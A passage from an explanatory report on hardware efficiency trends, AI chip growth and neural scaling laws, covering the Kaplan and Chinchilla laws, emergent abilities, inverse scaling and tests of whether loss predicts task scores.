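Later data give similar rates. *Evolution of computing energy efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) found that supercomputers' efficiency doubled every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023, while their performance doubled every 1.85. If both trends describe the same machines, power use grew by about 7 percent a year. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the most efficient supercomputer went from 4.5 billion operations per joule in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023, a 15-fold gain. Koomey's original rate would have given about 80-fold. The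 most efficient AI chips improved slightly faster than supercomputers, with efficiency doubling every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

Koomey and Naffziger argued that full-load efficiency had become the wrong measure for most computers, which run at full load only 1 to 2 percent of the time. They divided a computer's maximum speed by its average power use over a year and called the result typical-use efficiency. This measure doubled every 1.7 years for AMD's notebook chips from 2008 to 2016, close to the old pace.

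Most of this gain came from cutting the power that idle parts use, so typical-use efficiency can rise even if computation itself takes no less energy. The improvement is also limited, as the two authors acknowledge, because the energy used at full load dominates again once idle power is near zero. Naffziger's employer had an interest in a measure on which its chips did well. The measure is also of little use for AI chips, because data centres keep them busy.

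Efficiency at full load may not have much room to improve either. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum energy for current transistor technology at around 0.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. On Epoch AI's figures, an H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules for a 16-bit operation, so efficiency could double fewer than three times before reaching that limit. However, the limit depends on what counts as an operation, and operations on shorter numbers take less energy.

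### Chips for work that divides

A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a large table of weights. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that takes a million multiplications, and none depends on the result of another. The parallel fraction p in Amdahl's formula is therefore very close to 1, so thousands of slow cores can replace a few fast ones.

A GPU also saves energy by applying each instruction to many numbers at once. A general-purpose core spends much of its energy fetching and decoding instructions and predicting which ones come next. The GPU's tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single step, save even more by doing more arithmetic per instruction.

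Neural networks also tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so chips can run them using shorter numbers. The circuitry for a multiplication grows with roughly the square of the number of bits, so an 8-bit multiplier needs about a sixteenth of the circuitry of a 32-bit one. According to Epoch AI, the raw number of operations that GPUs do per second has grown by around 20 percent a year, and tensor cores and shorter numbers have added further gains. Shorter numbers are a limited source of growth, much like the circuit cleverness that Moore saw running out in 1975. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes only three halvings and leaves few bits to remove.

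Little of this helps a program whose steps depend on one another. Thompson's example is Stata, a statistics package that its makers had rewritten for multicore chips. The median command ran 2.7 times as fast on eight cores as on one. Logistic regression, which breaks into nearly independent calculations, ran 6.5 times as fast. A time-series method called ARIMA, in which each calculation uses earlier results, ran only 1.2 times as fast. Amdahl's law implies that about 97 percent of the work in logistic regression can be divided among cores, compared with about 19 percent in ARIMA. Even with unlimited cores, ARIMA would run less than 1.25 times as fast as on one.

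*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) argued that this difference would reinforce itself. When all users bought the same kind of processor, their combined spending paid for its next improvement. As users with divisible work move to specialised chips, they stop paying for general-purpose ones, which then improve more slowly for everyone else.

### Which firms gained

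Thompson also looked for the effect in company accounts. If multicore chips speed up only software that can divide its work, firms that happened to own such software should have pulled ahead after 2005.

He used data on Swedish firms from 2001 to 2007, including a market-research survey of the software in use at 6,600 workplaces. He asked about 300 computer scientists to rate how well each type of software used several cores on a seven-point scale, and roughly a fifth replied. Each workplace's score was the simple average of its software's ratings. He measured productivity as sales divided by a weighted combination of labour, capital and materials.

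Thompson found that productivity growth rose more between 2001–2003 and 2005–2007 at firms with higher scores. Each standard deviation in the score was associated with an extra 0.75 percentage points a year, a large difference between firms. When the test used only the ranking of software types, the figure was 0.62 points. Firms in the top and bottom thirds had been about equally productive before 2005, and over the whole period the top third's productivity grew 2.5 points more. The same test on 2002, when there was no change in chips, showed no effect.

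These estimates come from an early draft that Thompson marked as preliminary and not for citation, so the figures may have changed since. The summary of a 2023 version, *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law*, repeats the main finding that firms with unsuitable software gained much less from later chips.

The design's strength is that a firm choosing accounting software in 2001 had no reason to consider how many cores it could use, even though engineers had warned about heat for years. The measurement is weaker because the scores rest on a small number of replies, describe software as it was at the time of the survey instead of in 2004, and give a rarely used program the same weight as one that runs all day. The effect is also surprisingly large and fast, given that Intel's first dual-core desktop chips went on sale in 2005 and firms replace their computers over several years. The study is decent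 evidence that the split affected ordinary businesses, but the estimate of 0.75 points may be too high.

### Memory cells stopped shrinking

The density of on-chip memory has since stopped keeping pace with that of logic, the circuits that compute. A processor keeps the data it needs soonest in on-chip memory, which usually takes six transistors per bit. In the 5-nanometre process that TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, introduced in 2020, the smallest memory cell covered 0.021 square micrometres. The first version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process made the cell about 5 percent smaller. The version that most customers adopted kept the cell at 0.021 square micrometres but made logic about 1.6 times as dense as in the 5-nanometre process.

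If memory takes up half of a chip's area, making only the logic 1.6 times as dense makes the whole chip just 1.23 times as dense. TSMC's 2-nanometre process, which entered production in late 2025, made memory denser again, but only by about 10%.

Designers had already packed memory cells about as tightly as they could. Very small transistors also differ slightly from one another, and a cell with badly matched transistors can lose its bit. Much of the recent gain in logic density came from rearranging circuits to use fewer or narrower transistors, but memory cells leave little room for such changes. Some chipmakers now put part of the memory on a separate chip, made with an older and cheaper process, and stack the two chips.

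### How much of AI's chip growth is spending

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy the H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak rate of 8-bit operations, measured in multiples of the H100's rate.

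This growth comes from both larger budgets and better chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a likely range of 36 to 66 percent. Spending would have to grow by roughly 70 percent a year to account for the rest of the 2.5-fold annual growth (2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7). On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 56 percent of the growth and performance per dollar for 44 percent. This split is approximate because the two estimates cover different periods and use different units.

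Spending's share of the growth is larger in data on individual machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI systems also grew 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. By the same calculation, spending accounts for about 70 percent of the growth. Each year, the systems' power use doubled, while their performance per watt rose by only 34 percent. Desktop computers reached their cooling limit in 2004, but AI companies have so far been able to build larger sites and buy more electricity.

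Operations per second are also becoming a less complete measure of what AI chips can do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 estimate that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A likely reason is that a language model writes one token at a time and reads its weights from memory for each one, so faster memory lets a chip run more agents even if its peak arithmetic rate stays the same.

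## Neural scaling laws and the first doubts about loss, 2020 to 2023

In 2020, researchers published the best-known formulas for forecasting a language model's loss. These neural scaling laws helped persuade AI companies to spend heavily on chips, but the researchers had already asked in the same paper whether lower loss would keep improving performance on real tasks.

### Tokens, parameters, compute and loss

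A language model reads text as tokens and gives a probability to every possible next token. It calculates these probabilities from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

To compute the cross-entropy loss, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in the held-back text, then average the results. A token that the model was certain of adds nothing, one that it gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.05 adds 3.0. A model with a loss of 3 is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A loss of 2 corresponds to about seven.

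Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For GPT-3 this gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. A developer with a fixed compute budget who doubles the size of the model has to halve the amount of training text.

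### A million times the compute for half the loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other two were not holding the model back. This means that each doubling of model size, for example, reduced loss by the same percentage. The model's shape mattered little. A shallow, wide network and a deep, narrow one with the same number of parameters had losses within a few percent of each other.

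For compute, when the developer divides it in the best way between model size and data, the law is

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050,

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11 percent. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million times the compute. This formula has no floor, so it treats all of the loss as reducible.

*The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, points out that the loss on Kaplan and colleagues' graph falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold, an increase within the range they tested. The essay calls this "poor but predictable scaling" and argues that AI leaders were impressed because companies could still afford to increase compute by a factor of thousands. A company deciding whether to spend that much would want to know in advance what loss it would get.

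Kaplan and colleagues gave two reasons why the laws could not hold indefinitely. First, text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero. Second, their equations contradicted each other at large scale. Extra compute was best used mostly to enlarge the model, so training data would grow slowly. Past a certain point, the compute law predicted a lower loss than a model could reach with that little data. They estimated this point at about 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. By 2022 the largest models had used nearly that much compute.

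### How Kaplan's advice on model size misled developers

The equations also implied that as compute (C) increased, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of training data only as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. The paper concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

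Developers favored model size over training text even more than Kaplan's exponents implied. Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, and used about 2.7 times the compute. Kaplan's exponents imply about 30 percent more training text for that increase in compute, but MT-NLG used 10 percent less than GPT-3. Most large models of the time used about 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 had, so developers who copied GPT-3's recipe are partly to blame for using too little training text.

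In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that these models were much too large for the amount of text they had seen. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best balance in three ways, one of which was to fit the formula

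L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, because even perfect knowledge of the language would not reveal exactly what a writer will say next. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated it at 1.69. The second term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which limits the patterns a model can represent however well it is trained. The third, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, in a limited number of steps. The fitted values were A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

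The table below applies these values to three large models of the time and to Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained to test the result. The losses for GPT-3 and MT-NLG are only illustrative, because their developers used different training text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.002 |
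| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.042 | 0.259 | 1.991 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

On these figures, tripling the number of parameters from GPT-3 to MT-NLG lowered the loss by about 0.01. The drop from Gopher to Chinchilla was five times as large, although Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and used about the same compute.

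All three of DeepMind's methods led to nearly the same conclusion, that model size and data should increase in about equal proportion. For a model of Chinchilla's size, that means about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0, and it did worse in only four subjects. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4 percent, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. It also needed less compute to run, because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

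Hoffmann and colleagues traced the earlier mistake partly to the schedule by which developers gradually shrink the adjustments to a model's parameters during training. A model reaches its best loss when this schedule ends at about the same time as training, but Kaplan's group used one schedule length for all its models. The loss partway through a long run is higher than the final loss of a shorter run with its own schedule, so reading results from the middle of runs made training on less data look worse than it was. Kaplan's group had found that the schedule hardly mattered for models trained until they stopped improving, but it recommended stopping well before that point.

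The other reason was that Kaplan extrapolated from smaller models. Many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million. The best model size follows a slight curve on a logarithmic plot, so a straight line fitted to small models gives the wrong size for large ones.

The chip industry's 2005 roadmap also gave developers a wrong number to plan by, because its model of clock speed left out power, which became the main constraint. Kaplan's group, by contrast, included the right quantities and described the loss well over the range they tested. Their advice was wrong because it depended on the ratio between two small exponents, which a fixed setting had distorted, and because companies applied it to models a hundred times larger than any the group had tested. The mistake lasted about two years and wasted a lot of compute, but correcting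 it made loss fall faster than planned.

DeepMind's law is also an empirical fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, and they noticed a slight bend in their data that suggested even smaller models might be best. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed the confidence intervals of their formula. Developers now often train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because smaller models are cheaper to run for millions of users.

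The two laws also differ in how much additional compute reduces the loss. In the DeepMind formula, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks roughly as C^−0.15 when the developer balances size and data. Halving that part takes about 90 times the compute, compared with a million times under the other law. But for a model like Chinchilla, whose loss is already close to the floor, this would lower the total only from 1.94 to about 1.81. How much that improvement matters depends on what the model can do at each loss, which neither formula includes.

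### Why a smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in scores

Many tasks require an answer that is entirely right. Suppose an answer is 50 tokens long, a single wrong token spoils it, and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p^50.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per answer token | Chance that all 50 tokens are right |
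|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 7.7% |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 95% |

As per-token accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the success rate rises from about 0.5 percent to about 60 percent. Someone who saw only the success rate might conclude that the model had suddenly learned the task, although its per-token accuracy had improved steadily.

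Chipmakers face this arithmetic too, because a chip has to survive hundreds or thousands of manufacturing steps. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* gives the example of a process with 1,000 steps. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, only 37 percent of the chips work, but at 99.99 percent about 90 percent do.

Real mistakes are not independent. They can cluster in the answers to questions the model misunderstands, leaving its other answers entirely correct. If every answer were either all right or all wrong, an average accuracy of 0.90 would mean a success rate of 90 percent, and the score would rise as smoothly as the accuracy. Most tasks fall between that extreme and full independence.

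The loss in the table also differs from the pretraining loss that scaling laws forecast. Pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text, and the tokens in a correct answer to a chemistry question are a tiny part of that text. A model can improve a great deal on those tokens while the average barely changes, and the average can fall because the model has improved at something else.

### Emergent abilities and the metric objection

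In 2022 Wei, Tay and colleagues, a group led by Google researchers, collected cases in which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. Their paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defines an ability as emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. By this definition, nobody could have predicted the ability by extending the scores of smaller models.

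On three-digit addition, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score jumped. Another example was Word in Context, a test in which models judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and a similar design, later did better than chance, so greater scale had been enough.

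Wei and colleagues knew all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress. On six of the tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models whose scores were flat. But they thought the scoring was at best a partial explanation for sharp rises, because these also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, where small errors can't add up over a long answer.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method caused most of the jumps. They assumed that loss falls smoothly with model size, derived the same formula as in the 50-token example, and tested it on arithmetic with GPT-3 models. On four-digit addition, performance jumped with model size when they scored answers as right or wrong, but improved steadily when they counted the wrong digits in the same outputs.

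They also found that the small models' scores of zero came partly from short tests. A model that answers correctly 0.5 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of getting nothing right on a 100-question test. With more questions, all the GPT-3 models they tested did better than chance.

The Stanford researchers then looked at published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer. The other gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option, and none otherwise. Under the second method, the probability of the correct option can rise steadily for a long time before it overtakes the others and the score changes, which partly answers the objection about multiple-choice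 tasks. When the researchers scored one family of models on these probabilities instead, the jumps disappeared.

This is strong evidence that many of the jumps came from scoring, but the jumps can still matter. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a sum with four of its five digits right is of little use to a customer who needs the correct answer. For such tasks, the all-or-nothing score is closer to what people care about. A developer could still use the smoother measure to forecast that score, but only after working out how the two are related.

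Some later results also support the view that jumps in performance can be real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two sets of exams began to improve only when pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differed only in their random starting point fell into two clusters on an addition task, and the split remained under a continuous measure. So the average trend may be smooth while the result of a developer's one expensive training run depends partly on luck.

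The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin raised a different objection in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024). They agreed that researchers can test whether loss falls as a power law, but found this uninteresting unless lower loss brings new abilities. They considered the prediction of new abilities more important, but impossible to refute unless its supporters say which abilities will appear and when.

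### GPT-4's advance predictions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that the company made before GPT-4 had finished training, including a specific prediction about one ability.

The first was the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. The company fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the actual loss was very close to the prediction.

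The second forecast was for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI forecast the average of the logarithms of these rates, rather than their plain average, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Taking the logarithm turns p^50 in the 50-token example into 50 × ln(p), which changes in proportion to the loss on the answer's tokens. On this scale, going from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in 1,000 counts as much as going from 10 percent to 100 percent.

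OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because small models solved them too rarely to give a measurable pass rate. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI said its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

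These forecasts are better evidence than a curve drawn after the results were known, and the second shows that a developer could predict a useful skill from much smaller models. But the method needs small models that succeed at least occasionally, so it can't predict the abilities that small models seem to lack, which are the ones in dispute. OpenAI also withheld the model's size and training compute, so outsiders couldn't repeat the exercise. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored around the 10th. OpenAI wrote that some capabilities remained hard to predict and that it hoped to register forecasts for more of them.

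### Tasks on which larger models did worse

In the addition example, the score and the loss improve together, though at different rates. On some other tasks, scores fell as loss improved. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a public contest to find such tasks, with a $250,000 prize pool. Of the 99 entries, 11 won third prizes and none met the standard for a higher prize.

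In one winning task, a model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a misspelling such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copied the mistake, and larger ones more often corrected it. Correct spelling is far more common in ordinary text, so a model that assigns it a higher probability has a lower loss but is worse at this task. In another task, Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given its odds. In all the worked examples, good bets win and bad bets lose, but in the final question the outcome goes against the odds. Larger models were more likely to judge the bet by its outcome.

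McKenzie and colleagues suggested four causes. Larger models may rely more on memorised text than on their instructions, imitate bad reasoning in the training data, solve an easier task that resembles the real one, or draw the wrong lesson from the examples in the prompt. Any of these could make performance worse as loss falls, because the same learning causes both.

Many of the trends soon reversed. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the 11 tasks on PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as the largest model in the contest. Performance kept getting worse on only four tasks, fell and then rose again on six, and improved throughout on one. GPT-4 later reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect too.

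The Google researchers tentatively suggested that small models guess because they can do neither the real task nor the easier one that resembles it, that medium-sized models do the easier task and so get the wrong answer, and that large models can tell the two apart. Adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the decline on the remaining four tasks.

Even after these reversals, PaLM's largest version was no better than its smallest on several of the tasks, and some scores were near or below chance. Contestants had searched for tasks on which existing models got worse as they grew, so it is not surprising that a larger model broke some of the patterns. But a forecaster in 2022 who extended the downward trends would have been wrong about most of these tasks, even though the trends held across several companies' models. On one task, which tests whether a model ignores instructions hidden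 in its input, performance instead improved with scale at first and then got worse.

### What explains the laws

Dennard and his colleagues derived their rules from the physics of a transistor. The exponents are all whole numbers that follow from the geometry and the voltages, and in 1974 they could already tell from the same physics that leakage would not scale. Researchers found neural scaling laws by fitting curves to the results of training runs. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, which made it "difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted".

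The fitted exponents also depend on the choice of formula. The exponent for model size is 0.076 in Kaplan's law and 0.34 in DeepMind's, partly because DeepMind's formula includes a floor on the loss. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that this exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent ways the data can vary. By this formula, d is about 53 for Kaplan's exponent and about 12 for DeepMind's. We can't use the theory to tell which exponent is right without a separate measurement of d for language.

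*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) presents the best available theory, which predicts the scaling exponent for training data from two measured properties of the text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as they get further apart. The other is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as more of the preceding text is known. Roughly, a model needs more data to detect the weaker correlations between distant tokens, and once it can use them, its predictions improve by an amount that the second property determines. The predicted exponents involve no adjustable constants, and they closely matched the results of training two kinds of model on a collection of simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

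This explains the exponent when data is the limit. It does not explain the exponents for model size or compute, which developers also need to plan a training run, and the test used two fairly small text datasets. Other researchers doubt that the data alone determine the exponents. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), they may also depend on network design and training method. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that in some conditions the exponents are the same whatever the data, and that researchers should instead study the constants that multiply the power laws.

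All of these theories are about loss. Even a complete one would not be enough to determine how well a model with a given loss writes code or answers exam questions, because that also depends on which tokens the model has become better at predicting.

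## Tests of whether loss predicts task performance, 2024 to 2026

Before developers train a large model, they often forecast its score on a task in two steps. First, they train a series of small models, fit a curve relating loss to training compute, and extend it to predict the large model's loss. Then they fit a second curve relating the small models' task scores to their losses, and use it to convert the predicted loss into a predicted score. The neural scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 cover only the first step.

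Errors in the two steps can add up. Suppose that scores on a four-option multiple-choice test rise from 25 percent, which is guessing, towards 95 percent, and that the small models suggest this curve:

score = 25 + 70 / (1 + e^(20 × (L − 2.0))),

where L is the loss. A developer who expects a loss of 2.00 will forecast a score of 60 percent. The table shows what happens if either step is slightly wrong.

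| Actual loss | Loss at the middle of the actual curve | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 2.00 | 60% |
| 2.02 | 2.00 | 53% |
| 2.00 | 1.98 | 53% |
| 2.02 | 1.98 | 47% |
| 2.02 | 2.02 | 60% |

A 1 percent error in the loss lowers the score by 7 points, and an equally small error in the curve's position lowers it by another 6. In the last row, the two errors cancel, so the forecast is right by luck.

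The curve is also hard to locate from small models' scores. In this example, any model with a loss above 2.3 scores within 0.2 points of guessing, so its score gives almost no information about where the rise begins.

### Forecasts for over-trained models

*Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, tested whether the two-step method works for over-trained models. Over-training means giving a model more training tokens than DeepMind's ratio of about 20 per parameter, usually to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. According to the paper, Meta trained its Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 290 tokens per parameter and its Llama 3 model with 8 billion on about 1,900.

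Gadre and colleagues rewrote DeepMind's formula in terms of training compute, C, and the number of tokens per parameter, M:

L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η.

E is the floor on the loss, and a, b and η are constants to fit. Over-training changes the part in brackets but not the exponent on C. The loss of over-trained models should therefore fall with compute at the usual rate, from a higher starting point.

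If η is 0.15 and the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 640 tokens per parameter has only about 14 percent more loss above the floor than the best model for the same training compute. It also has less than a fifth as many parameters, so it takes much less compute to run.

The researchers trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text. They predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much compute as all the runs used for the fit. That prediction was off by 0.7 percent, and their prediction for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter was equally close.

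For the second step they used the formula

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL),

where the error rate is the share of wrong answers and ε, k and γ are again constants to fit. They applied it to the average error rate on 17 tasks. They had chosen these from a set of 46 because at least one of their models with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. The table gives their errors in forecasting the 6.9-billion-parameter model, as a percentage of its true error rate.

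| Training text | ARC-Easy (school science) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | OpenBookQA (elementary science) | HellaSwag (likely next event) | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.94% |

The forecasts for single tasks are poor. If a model gets 30 percent of the HellaSwag questions wrong, a forecast that is off by 80 percent would be either 54 percent or 6 percent. The forecasts of the average are much better, probably because forecasts that are too high for some tasks offset forecasts that are too low for others. The 0.05 percent error is also partly luck, since it is smaller than the error in the loss forecast used to produce it. The same method missed the average by 3.6 percent for the over-trained model with 1.4 billion parameters.

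The second step also needed larger models. When the researchers left a 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, their error for the RedPajama average rose from 0.05 percent to 10.64 percent. Including it required 11 times as much compute as forecasting loss. As in the multiple-choice example, the smaller models were probably too low on the curve to show its shape.

A good forecast of the average is useful for comparing two ways of training a model, but less useful for predicting whether the next model will be able to do a particular job.

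Developers can improve the second step by measuring loss on the correct answers to the task's own questions instead of on general text. Meta used losses of this kind for Llama 3 in 2024, according to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025). This measure is closer to what developers care about, but it requires separate curves for every task, and they still have to predict the score from the loss.

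### What 39 percent of tasks means

Lourie and colleagues went back to all 46 tasks on which Gadre's group had tested its models, including those it left out of its average. They looked at whether each task's scores followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. A straight line is easy to extend to larger models. They found a close fit for 18 tasks, or 39 percent, and sorted the other 28 into five groups:

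- Inverse: scores fall as loss falls.
- Nonmonotonic: scores change direction along the way.
- Noisy: scores improve, but with a lot of scatter.
- Trendless: scores show no clear relation to loss.
- Breakthrough: scores stay low and then rise steeply, along an S-shaped curve.

Loss also matters for some tasks outside the 39 percent. Scores in the noisy and breakthrough groups improve as loss falls, but a developer can't forecast them with a straight line. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so other researchers might have counted somewhat more or fewer than 18.

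The models were also small by the standards of 2025. Gadre's group noted that its models scored close to chance on the MMLU exams, so larger models might have shown a trend on some of the tasks that had none. The 46 tasks came from one package of testing software and were not a random sample of what people want from language models. The result still counts against any general law, because a developer who assumes that scores on a standard task will follow a straight line has a good chance of being wrong.

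The paper's other results show how much the trend depends on details of the experiment, such as which text researchers use to measure loss. When they used C4, a collection of filtered English web pages, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same HellaSwag curve. When they used code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models did much better on HellaSwag than the RedPajama models at any given loss. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains code and C4 has little of it. This raised the C4 models' loss on code but didn't hurt them on HellaSwag, which is about everyday situations and doesn't require code.

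On CoQA, a set of conversations about passages of text, models trained on RedPajama looked better than those trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on code. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons.

Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. Three of them showed clearly different trends:

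- On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre's data but followed a clean curve in the other group's. The two groups had used different numbers of answer choices.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other group's data showed no trend, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend appeared over the wider range in Gadre's data.
- On MMLU, scores rose in both sets of data, but the shape of the curve and the amount of scatter were very different.

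They set one of the ten aside because one version of the testing software listed the wrong answers as correct. Some irregular curves may therefore come from the tests rather than the models.

### How much a perfect loss forecast would help

The error in a two-step forecast combines mistakes from both steps. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) isolated the second step, predicting task scores from loss, by using models' actual loss instead of a forecast. They fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to score for each of 66 tasks, using records of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters trained on 24 collections of text. They then tested the curves on held-out models, including some from other model families. The predicted scores were still off by 3.56 percentage points on average.

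An error of that size may be acceptable for a task on which scores range from 25 to 90 percent, but it is large for comparing small models, whose scores often differ by only a few points. On HellaSwag, the curves were off by 4.0 points, while predicting the average score of the earlier models was off by 6.6.

Hu and colleagues also trained a neural network to make the same predictions. The network received a model's scores from the first fifth of its training and the probabilities that the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens. The network's average error was 1.99 points. Comparing it with the S-shaped curves doesn't directly test how much information the loss contains, because the curves did not use the early scores.

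Two other versions of the network allow a fairer comparison. One received the early scores and the model's average probability per token, which is closely related to average loss. The other received only the early scores. On eight of the ten standard tests with separately reported errors, the network did better without the average. When a developer already has some scores from a training run, average loss may add very little. The individual token probabilities did help, so averaging them removed useful information.

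The fitted curves also had larger errors for models that were less like those used to fit them. Errors for models from two other families were around four times as large as for a repeat of a familiar run with a new random starting point. Both families differed from the original models in training text and size, and one also differed in basic design.

### When the training data stay the same

The training data affect the relation between loss and task performance because loss is an average. Suppose a developer measures loss on text that is 20 percent code and 80 percent prose. One model has a loss of 1.0 on the code and 2.5 on the prose, and another has 1.8 and 2.3. Both average 2.2, but the first predicts code much better and will probably write better programs. If both models had been trained on the same mixture of text, they would be more likely to have similar losses on the code and on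 the prose.

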